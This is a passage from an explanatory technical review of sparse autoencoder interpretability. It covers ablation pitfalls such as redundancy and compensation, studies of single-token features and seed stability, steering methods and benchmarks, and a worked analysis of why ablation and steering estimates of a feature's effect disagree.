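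*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post by kubadvorak, compares the projection and ablation versions of the metric and reports that projection is now the standard in SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. The post applies both versions to a new property, whether a word starts with a capital letter. Projection flagged 12 per cent of 130 tokens, against 3 per cent for random directions, though the 95 per cent intervals of the two figures just overlap. Ablation found no absorption in 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B. The larger model did the task with 91 per cent accuracy, and the ablation version still detected absorption in spelling at the same layer, so the zero is not explained by the model being unable to do the task or by the test being unable to detect absorption at that layer.

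kubadvorak concludes that projection appears to over-report on this property. That may be right, but the zero is itself a null ablation result. As the post suggests, the SAE may spread capitalisation over several features. In that case the ablation version, which needs one dominant feature, would give zero even if the model relied on all of them. The evidence also comes from only one well-sampled property and one family of SAEs. Removing the suspected features together would help decide between the two readings.

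### Redundancy

A tiny network can show why joint removal matters. Suppose that two features have activations a and b, and that the output is

min(1, a + b).

With a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either feature leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing both brings it to 0. Each feature looks irrelevant when ablated alone, although the two together account for the whole output.

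The first-order effect, which predicts the result of an edit from the gradient, is also zero here, because a small change to a sum of 2 leaves the output at its ceiling. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by raising both activations together from 0 to 1 and averaging the slope along the way. The slope for each activation is 1 in the first half of this path and 0 in the second, so each feature receives a credit of 0.5.

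Partial redundancy can make one feature look important and its partner look useless. If the output is the larger of a = 1 and b = 0.6, removing a lowers it from 1 to 0.6, while removing b changes nothing. The single effects add up to 0.4, but removing both features lowers the output by 1. A joint effect well above the sum of the single effects indicates redundancy. Removing an irrelevant feature adds nothing to the effect, whichever other features the researcher removes with it.

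In practice, it is hard to know which features to remove together. If 100 features fire on a token, they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search to features that fire on the same tokens or contribute to the same probe direction. Even then, part of the backup may lie in the reconstruction error. Researchers can test for this by removing the probe's direction from the whole hidden state, including the error.

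### Compensation by later layers

Backup can also arise after the edit. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1.2, but a later attention head reacts to the altered hidden state and adds 1.1 more than it otherwise would. The logit then falls by only 0.1. This differs from redundancy within the hidden state, because the replacement did not exist when the researcher removed the feature.

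To detect compensation, a researcher can hold the outputs of the later components at their values from the original run and repeat the ablation. In this example, the full drop of 1.2 would appear. The researcher can also follow the effect through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an intermediate hidden state. A drop that is large just after the edit and shrinks in later layers points to compensation. If the feature is irrelevant, neither method shows a drop.

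In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found that removing features from an image classifier had small effects where the network had little opportunity to compensate. The classifier divides each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and names the aircraft family with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE on the last hidden states before the network averages over the patches and classifies the result, then chose eight features with recognisable themes such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 patches where it fired most strongly.

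| Intervention | Average drop in the right family's logit | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature at its strongest patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all 49 patches | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all 49 patches | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the strongest patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The chosen features did contribute, since removing them had more effect than removing random ones. Sharma attributes the gap between removal and blurring to evidence spread over many features and patches. If the last steps of the classifier are close to linear, the effects of single features roughly add up, and it would take about 46 removals of average size to match the larger blur. In that case, many features would each contribute a little, with no hidden backup like the one in the min(1, a + b) example.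 But blurring destroys everything in the region, so it is a poor guide to how much effect one feature should have. Sharma leaves removing sets of features to future work, so the explanation remains untested. In language models, Hoang and colleagues removed nine features at once, which shows how large the effect of a set can be.

### Single-token features in six language models

Whether a null result is genuine is easier to judge when there is little doubt about what the feature represents. In the July 2026 preprint *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues therefore studied features that respond to one word and its variants, such as one that fires on "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following". Their survey covered 3.9 million features in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

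The SAEs came from three families: GemmaScope (which the study groups with an older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope, and a set of BatchTopK SAEs from independent researchers. For the main ablations, Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one token's input embedding, and clearly higher than with the next closest token's. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, zero-ablated each feature wherever it fired, and recorded the average change in its token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same SAE that fired about as strongly.

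In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly further than for the controls, after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the results for the seven combinations of model and SAE that cover the full depth of a model.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token keeps its rank | Layers with effects further on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% | 25 of 26 |
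| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% | 24 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% | 10 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% | 11 of 32 |

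A token "keeps its rank" if its logit lens rank among all tokens, measured at the SAE's own layer, stays within about twice its earlier value. The last column counts the layers where ablation significantly changed the logit lens reading at at least one later layer.

Significance here applies to groups of features, and most of the effects are tiny. A fall of 0.0024 in one logit changes that token's odds by about 0.24 per cent. The size of the effect also varied with the kind of word. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58 per cent of number features, 38 per cent of function-word features and 13 per cent of ordinary-noun features. It is therefore an overstatement to call the typical single-token feature necessary, though some have large effects.

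The readout may also miss part of what the features do. A single-token feature often fires on its own word, when the model is predicting the next one. The logit for the feature's word then measures how strongly the model predicts a repeat of that word. Removing the feature could greatly change the predictions for other words and still leave this logit almost unchanged.

### Redundant features or insensitive measures

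Cho and colleagues call LlamaScope features locally redundant because the token keeps its rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time after a feature is removed. They measure rank with the logit lens, which reads the hidden state immediately after the edit, before any later layer can respond. A steady rank could mean that the rest of the hidden state also supports the token or, equally, that the feature contributed little, and this measure alone cannot distinguish the two. Removing control features had almost no effect on the token's logit, and the token kept its rank in at least 99.96 per cent of those cases.

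The Llama-3.1-8B results make the redundancy label even less convincing. Removing a feature from this model leaves the token's rank unchanged more often than in any other model, but it also causes by far the largest median drop in the final logit, enough to divide the token's odds by about 1.45. A token that is well ahead of the others can keep its rank despite a drop of that size.

In their abstract, Cho and colleagues contrast GemmaScope and BatchTopK features with LlamaScope features "on the same base model", but they did not run that comparison. They tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two families only on Gemma and GPT-2 models, so the SAE family and the model changed together. They acknowledge that training data, dictionary width, training recipe and a later conversion of the LlamaScope activation function also differ between families.

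GemmaScope and BatchTopK can be compared more fairly because both cover the same two Gemma models. Across 627 pairs of features matched by token, ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature. The difference could be much larger for individual tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK and 0.38 with GemmaScope. The choice of SAE can therefore change how important a token's feature looks within one model, although on Gemma-2-2B ablation left the token's rank unchanged about equally often in both families.

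Cho and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of the activation function with SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. In 142 pairs matched by token, JumpReLU features lowered the rank by an average of 311 places and TopK features by 200. BatchTopK had produced the larger effects in the previous comparison. From this reversal, they concluded that the activation function does not explain the differences between families, but that the training recipe may.

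That conclusion is reasonable but provisional. When Cho and colleagues measured logits on the same layer, removing TopK features did more damage than removing JumpReLU features at most settings. The average drop for TopK was 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100, while for JumpReLU it stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity level. Which type does more damage therefore depends on the readout and on how many features may fire. A comparison of two JumpReLU SAEs trained with different recipes at that layer gives stronger evidence that the recipe matters. The median damage to the token's rank, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, was 2.06 for the first SAE and 0.51 for the second, which is from GemmaScope. One possible reason is that only the GemmaScope SAE has decoder directions of length one.

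The effect of ablation also depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, ablation lowered the final logit by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last quarter. But early ablations disturbed intermediate readings about 16 times as much as late ones. A researcher who looked only at the token's final logit could therefore dismiss an early feature whose removal changes much of what happens in later layers.

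Cho and colleagues also found that single-token features have decoder directions more similar to one another than those of other features. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between two single-token features was 0.103, against 0.022 for other features, a ratio of 4.7. The ratio ranged from 2.1 under a loose definition of a single-token feature to 5.2 under a strict one. Even 0.103 is a small overlap, so the clustering does not mean that the features are copies of one another. It also does not show that any one of them is necessary.

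Selecting features by their direction may account for part of the ablation effect. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the logit by an average of 1.91, but removing the other features whose directions were closest to the same tokens lowered it by 1.32. The selected features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers checked this way. The results may not extend to features for phrases or abstract ideas, which Cho and colleagues leave for later work.

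### The same feature in an SAE trained from another seed

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed gives a different dictionary. A researcher who repeats an ablation with the new SAE may find no effect, or a different one, even if the original result was correct. In a single-author study, Li measured how often this happens in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li did not test any language models.

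In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and sampled 128 features from each. An algorithm paired every feature with one in each of the other SAEs so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then removed the original feature and its match separately. If Δ is the change in the network's output from the first removal and Δ′ the change from the second, the error is

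‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

with the top and bottom each summed over the same 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A matched ablation with no effect has an error of exactly 1, and one that changes the output in the right direction but by half as much has an error of 0.25.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. None passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one with random decoder directions, or shuffled the matches among trained features. So some ablation effects survive retraining, but the share depends heavily on the setting.

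Matching decoder directions are not enough, because the two features must also fire on the same parts of the images and with similar strength. Li expresses the error at the SAE's own layer as

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across the image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.98, r = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the error is 0.82, far above the limit despite nearly identical directions.

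Pairs might also fail because the second SAE splits one feature's contribution among several features. Li tested this by building replacements from more than one feature. The first method added features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brought the combined contribution closest to the original. It raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560 in the most favourable setting and left it at 304 in the least favourable. A weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE did slightly better, with 1,852 and 345 passing pairs in the same two settings. Most failures therefore cannot come from a simple split.

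Depending on the setting, between 50 and 368 of the 640 sampled features passed with their match in all four other SAEs. As a set, these features usually accounted for more of the variance in the hidden states than random sets of the same size. They beat each of 200 random sets in all five SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 and in four of the five for SigLIP, but in only one of the five with the smaller dictionary.

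The error at the SAE's layer correctly predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One mistake persisted on new images. In that pair, the error was 0.178 at the SAE's layer, well within the passing range, but the later layers increased it to 0.451 at the output.

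## Steering: adding a feature and measuring what follows

Steering, unlike ablation, requires the researcher to choose how strongly to add a feature. In published evaluations, the performance of SAE steering ranges from poor to competitive, and much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the strength, the features and the labels.

### Adding, clamping and multiplying

In the preprint *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) distinguish three forms of steering. Additive steering adds the same multiple of d everywhere. Clamping overwrites the feature's activation with a target value. Multiplicative steering scales the feature's existing activation.

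The forms differ most when the feature is already active. The Paris feature from the ablation example had an activation of 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Suppose its activation is 0 on a prompt about cooking and 6 on one about the Louvre.

| Prompt | Activation before | After adding 4 | After clamping to 4 | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
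| Louvre | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Clamping to 4 raises the feature's activation on the cooking prompt, leaves it unchanged on the Eiffel Tower prompt and lowers it on the Louvre prompt. If each unit of d adds 0.3 to the logit of "Paris", the three changes are +1.2, 0 and −0.6. Their average is only +0.2, which hides the larger changes in each direction. Doubling the activation has no effect where the feature is inactive, and multiplying it by zero is the same as zero-ablation.

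In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried a version of clamping that raises low activations but never lowers high ones. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of ordinary clamping. They steered answers toward concepts unrelated to the instructions, so the features would seldom have been active already and ordinary clamping probably had little to lower. Lowering high activations could be a larger problem on prompts that contain the concept. Ordinary clamping also did worse than addition, with an average score of 0.088 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2.

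Two studies that both report clamping may have made different edits. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, overwrite the activation z, while Lin and colleagues' formula overwrites the projection of the hidden state onto d. In the invented SAE from the first section, feature 3 has an activation of 0 but a projection of −1.6, so clamping it to 2 adds 2 units of d under the first definition and 3.6 under the second.

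### From no effect to broken text

As steering strength rises, the text typically goes from unchanged to usefully changed to incoherent. Arad and colleagues illustrate this by steering a Gemma 2 model with a layer 22 feature for hair, starting from the opening "She saw". At low strength, the model writes about a woman in black clothes and does not mention hair. At the best strength, it writes about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. At high strength, it repeats the word "hair" until the text ends.

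Some features have no useful range of strengths between too weak and too strong. A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had no recognisable effect at low or medium strength. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". If a researcher tests only one strength, a failure could mean that the feature doesn't steer the model or that the strength was wrong.

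Wu and colleagues measured how responses changed with steering strength for several steering methods. In all of them, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction. The concept's presence rose and then fell with steering in the earlier layers they tested, and rose more or less steadily in the later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, which fits these results well.

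### How the test decides whether a feature passes

Most arguments about steering results concern the scoring. In AxBench, a language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for the other two gets 1.5, while one that scores 2 for the concept and 1 for the other two gets 1.2. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This scoring favours mild steering, and a feature that fills the text with its concept fails.

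The strength has to be chosen on different prompts from those used for scoring, or the researcher will just report the luckiest value. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. In their main experiment, Arad and colleagues picked the strength with the highest ratio of concept-related words to perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text. They also excluded any strength that produced more than three concept-related words per text on average. Such a cap is useful because perplexity can miss the worst failures. Once "hair" has appeared ten times in a text, for example, the eleventh is easy to predict.

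Comparing two methods at the same nominal strength can also mislead, since one may disturb the model far more than the other. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), a preprint, instead compares methods at strengths that shift the model's output distribution by the same amount.

Steering with the wrong sign can appear to have no effect. Bal matched SAE features to planted concepts by the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so a decoder direction pointing the opposite way also counted as a match. In one check, the matched weight was −0.82. Steering the feature "on" pushed the toy model's output below zero, the final ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. This mistake is easiest to make when the concept's direction comes from outside the SAE, because the SAE's own activations are never negative and so already determine the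 direction's sign.

Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering effects varied with the input and its wording, and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Passing a steering test on one neutral opening is therefore weak evidence about how steering will affect other text.

The label may be the largest source of false failures. *From Input to Output*, a preprint by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), used a language-model agent to describe what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Among 215 features of Gemma-2-2B with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent. One feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A researcher who steered with the second feature and checked whether the output mentioned progress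 would record a failure, although the feature has a recognisable effect. The exact percentage is uncertain because language models wrote the descriptions and did much of the judging.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues proposed a way to find the features worth steering before generating any text. They first apply the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits as representative of that feature.

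The input score measures whether the feature fires on those tokens. The token with the highest activation is recorded in each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these recorded tokens that appear on the list. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 and the hair feature scores 0.

The output score measures whether pushing the feature makes the model produce tokens on the list. The steps are as follows.

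1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
2. Add ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt to the chosen feature's activation, and run the rest of the model on the SAE's output.
3. Find the best-ranked token on the list, with rank r and probability p, and compute (1 − r/V) × p, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

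The rank term makes little difference in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token in 500th place still has a weight of 0.995, and its probability at that rank is tiny. The output score is therefore close to the highest probability of any listed token after one very strong steering intervention. The hair feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

They computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often steered the model in odd ways. For example, one with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write about lenses.

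Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering considerably. The test generated up to 20 tokens from each of 50 text openings and counted how many were on the feature's list. A score threshold of 0.9 raised the average from 0.5 to 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Depth explains part of the improvement, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8, but the filter also helped within those layers.

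This experiment is somewhat circular because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and the measure of success. A feature that promotes a few particular words will do well on both. A feature that made text more formal or more cautious, without favouring any short list of words, could fail both and still be useful. AxBench is a better check because its judge evaluates text for the concept in the feature's published label, without using the token list.

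### AxBench and the simpler baselines

Wu and colleagues compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model talk about a concept. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and two in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of GemmaScope features on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

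The competing methods required little to moderate compute. Prompting tells the model to include the concept. Difference-in-means averages the hidden states for texts with and without the concept and uses the difference as a steering vector. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns a single direction from labelled examples. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-9B, with the later results of Arad and colleagues in the last two rows.

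| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, SAE features steered less well than a baseline that only requires subtracting one average from another. Choosing features that were better at detecting concepts didn't improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to pick the feature that best recognised each concept, the average detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

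Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, and the gain over the published SAE scores is at least that large. But their rerun without any filter also scored well above the published numbers, and at layer 31 this accounted for three-quarters of the apparent gain. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher unfiltered scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They did not rerun the competing methods, whose scores might also have risen.

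The filtered SAE score also averages over only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. Filtering answers the objection that the original benchmark mixed features able to control output with many that never could, but it doesn't help a user who wants a particular concept whose feature was filtered out. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result.

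### Later results on the same comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the machine-written Neuronpedia labels were at fault. In their preprint of May 2026, they replaced these labels with topic tags that people had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and matched each tag to the feature whose firing best predicted it. They then steered two layers of Gemma-2-9B by clamping the chosen features. On several forums, these features scored about as high as the published LoRA result, but lower than prompting.

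Better labels seem to be the main reason SAE steering came closer to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe choosing a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept in AxBench too. Removing the output-score filter from the new pipeline made only a modest difference. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are easier targets than the old labels. Still, most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting closed on the part of the score that measures only the concept. The pipeline keeps only the 50 best matches per forum, so its result, like the output-score result, applies to a favourable selection of features.

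Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result for the output score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They ranked 500 AxBench features in different ways and averaged the steering score while varying how many they kept. Selection by a judge given descriptions of both the input and the output side scored 23.2 per cent higher than no selection and 30.5 per cent higher than selection by the output score, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. The model is smaller than the one Arad and colleagues used for their AxBench test, so both results may be right, but the filter clearly doesn't help in every setting. The judge's gain was also small in absolute terms, since the unfiltered average was 0.140 out of a possible 2.

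The same ordering appeared in a non-language model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), a preprint, tested 15 SAEs by building a steering vector from each one's most relevant features and adding it at a fixed length. All 15 outperformed a random direction, but 13 did worse than difference-in-means. Three SAEs with the same size and sparsity, trained from different random seeds, scored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent, so a comparison based on one SAE is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

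Current evidence suggests that an SAE feature can steer about as well as some supervised methods if it is chosen well, but usually not if it is chosen by its label alone. If the only goal is to make the model mention baseball, prompting is still the better option, but whether a feature has a causal effect doesn't depend on whether another method has a larger one.

### What steering can show that ablation cannot

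Steering can show a feature's effect on text that doesn't activate it, where ablation changes nothing. This is useful for features that fire rarely, and for features whose decoder direction represents a concept well but whose encoder misses many examples of it.

Steering can also detect a feature that ablation misses because another feature has the same effect. In the earlier min(1, a + b) example, removing either feature changed nothing when both activations were 1. On a prompt where both are 0, raising either activation to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so each feature can control the output even though neither is necessary for it.

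Steering is most informative on prompts where the concept is absent. If both features are already at 1, the output is at its ceiling and steering has no effect.

### States the model never reaches

The most serious objection to steering is that adding a large multiple of a feature's direction may produce a hidden state that no real text would. The model's response to that state may be no evidence of how it normally works.

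As an extreme case, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and the output is x + 5y, but y is 0 on every real prompt. Adding 1 to y raises the output by 5, while adding 1 to x raises it by only 1. A steering test would correctly rank y as the more powerful direction, even though the model never uses it on real prompts.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the hidden state in a direction along which real prompts never vary, no amount of data from those prompts can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. They also found that their own steering edits lay almost entirely outside the range of directions their prompts covered. This is partly due to sample size, because they compared each edit with groups of at most 11 prompts, which can differ in at most ten independent directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector would have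 about 99 per cent of its length outside such a range. Guo and colleagues note that a small observed range doesn't imply a small true one.

An SAE learns from real hidden states, so a feature that fires on real text, unlike y in the example, usually points in a direction along which those states vary. The more realistic worry is that the push may be many times larger than any natural activation, or may insert the concept beside others that never accompany it.

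One reply is to use small steps. Guo and colleagues pushed the hidden state slightly forwards and backwards along d and measured the difference in the output. The results closely matched the model's gradient, so both describe how sensitive the model is at a state it reached by itself. Small steps address the worry about distance but not the one about direction, because in the example above even a tiny push along y has an effect five times its size. They can also miss features that matter only past some threshold, and they show no effect when the output is at a ceiling.

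Another reply is to set the steering strength relative to the feature's natural maximum. If the Paris feature never exceeds 6 on real text, raising it from 2 to 5 keeps it within its usual range, while adding 60 does not. Many tests scale the push by a maximum activation but then multiply it by much more than 1. The clamping tests in AxBench went up to 100 times the maximum, and the output score uses a factor of ten. A high output score is therefore good evidence that a direction can change the model's output, but poor evidence that the model uses it. Guo and colleagues also tried pushes scaled to each feature's largest observed activation. The gradient still predicted the effects of these pushes better than a linear probe did, although a prediction made for small steps must fail at some point as the steps grow.

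Even an activation of normal size can be unnatural in a context where the feature is usually inactive, so it helps to steer where the feature is already active. By default, Liu and colleagues edit the token on which the feature fires most strongly in text that activates it. Raising an activation from 2 to 5 in such a text is about as close as steering gets to something the model might do unaided. However, this gives up steering's advantage of being able to test features on inputs where they are inactive. Researchers who need evidence from both kinds of input have to run both tests and report them separately.

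Even modest steering in a natural setting doesn't show how a feature produces its effect. Lin and colleagues give the example of a feature that reliably makes a reasoning model backtrack and check its work. The feature may represent the model's uncertainty, or it may only raise the probability of the word "Wait", after which the model backtracks as it would after any "Wait". One way to tell would be to block that word and see whether the steered model still backtracks.

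Their own experiment shows that most of a steering gain may not depend on which features are chosen. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with features selected because their activation depends on a wide stretch of the preceding text. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with these features and by 3.6 with random ones, a difference of about five problems.

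## Why ablation and steering disagree about the same feature

Adding a feature doesn't always raise the score of the right answer, even when removing it lowers the score. As already discussed, the feature may be inactive, a backup may replace it, or the push may be too large. But the two tests can conflict even when none of this happens and every edit is small, because they weight the same prompts differently.

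### One set of slopes, two averages

Let g be the slope of the output along the feature's decoder direction d in a given prompt, meaning the change in the output per unit of d for a very small push. The output can be any single number, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The slope differs between prompts because later layers respond differently to the same vector, which is also why Hoang and colleagues rarely found one fixed effect per feature. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) accounts for this variation by adding one unit of d in many contexts and computing a stability score that drops when the effects point in opposite directions.

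To first order, which means treating the output as a straight line over the length of the edit, adding one unit of d changes the output by g. Ablation adds −z units, so it changes the output by −zg. Averaged over prompts, the two effects are

steering: E[g]

ablation: −E[zg] = −E[z]E[g] − cov(z, g)

Here E is the average, and the covariance cov(z, g) is positive when the feature tends to fire more strongly where its slope is higher. Steering weights all prompts equally, while ablation weights each prompt by the feature's activation, so prompts where the feature is inactive contribute nothing to the ablation effect.

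Suppose a feature for Paris has an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.4 on the 10 per cent of prompts where the answer is "Paris". On the other 90 per cent it is inactive and its slope is −0.1, because pushing the model toward "Paris" takes probability away from the right answer.

| | Paris prompts (10%) | Other prompts (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation z | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slope g | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
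| Effect of steering by one unit | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Effect of ablation | −2.0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Adding the feature and removing it both lower the average output. The mean term, −E[z]E[g], is −0.5 × (−0.05) = +0.025, so a researcher who knew only the average activation and the average slope would expect ablation to raise the average output slightly. The covariance is E[zg] − E[z]E[g] = 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. Subtracting it from the mean term gives the actual effect of ablation, 0.025 − 0.225 = −0.2.

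Both results are correct. The ablation result is relevant to whether the model depends on the feature in ordinary use, while the steering result is relevant to a developer who plans to turn the feature up in every conversation. The results don't conflict on the Paris prompts alone, where steering raises the output by 0.4 and ablation lowers it by 2.0. The ablation effect is five times as large because the activation is 5.

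The same slopes predict that doubling the activation changes the output by zg, so its average effect is +0.2, the exact reverse of ablation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, treats doubling and ablation as settings of one multiplier, and no setting can activate an inactive feature. Ablation and additive steering therefore disagree in the example because steering also edits the prompts where the feature was inactive, not because one removes and the other adds.

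Mean-ablation edits those prompts too. If the replacement value is the average activation, 0.5, the mean term cancels, leaving only the covariance term, and the average effect is −0.225. Clamping the activation to 5 lowers the average by 0.45, and all of that loss comes from prompts unrelated to Paris.

Steering in both directions doesn't expose the problem. The feature supports the right answer wherever it fires, but subtracting one unit raises the average output by 0.05, which makes it seem that the feature works against that answer. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, prefers two-directional steering to ablation because ablation understates a feature's role when other features or tokens carry the same information. That is a good reason to steer, but the results still need to be separated by whether the feature was active.

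### How large the covariance term is in practice

For an edit at one token, the size of the covariance term relative to the mean term is the absolute correlation between z and g, multiplied by the coefficient of variation of z and that of g. A coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. In the Paris example the three numbers are 1, 3 and 3, so the covariance term is nine times as large as the mean term. A feature that fires at constant strength has a coefficient of variation of 3 if it fires on 10 per cent of prompts, and about 10 if it fires on 1 per cent. SAE features are trained to fire rarely, which also makes this kind of disagreement more likely.

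Guo and colleagues derived this formula in their October 2026 preprint and measured both terms in the four combinations of model and SAE described earlier. Their eleven tasks include recalling capitals and languages, giving the last letter of a word, completing the Mary-and-John task and doing two-digit arithmetic. The output is the log-probability of the right answer. They compared prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, because comparisons across groups mostly reflect differences between answers.

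The covariance term was larger than the mean term for 52 per cent of the selected feature–task pairs in GPT-2, 34 and 39 per cent in the two Gemma models, and 17 per cent in Llama. It reversed the sign of the total for 26 per cent of pairs in GPT-2, 17 and 18 per cent in the Gemma models, and 4 per cent in Llama. For pairs with a reversed sign, as in the Paris example, removing the feature and adding its average activation would move the output in the same direction, at least to first order.

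Many of the estimates are noisy. In the Gemma models, the covariance differed significantly from zero for only 85 of the 674 pairs tested. The proportions also depend on how the features were chosen. When Guo and colleagues considered only features that fired on the final token of at least 10 per cent of prompts, and chose those with the strongest statistical link to the answer, the covariance term was the larger in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases in the Gemma models. The formula predicts such a drop, because frequent firing keeps the coefficient of variation low.

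### What activation data cannot determine

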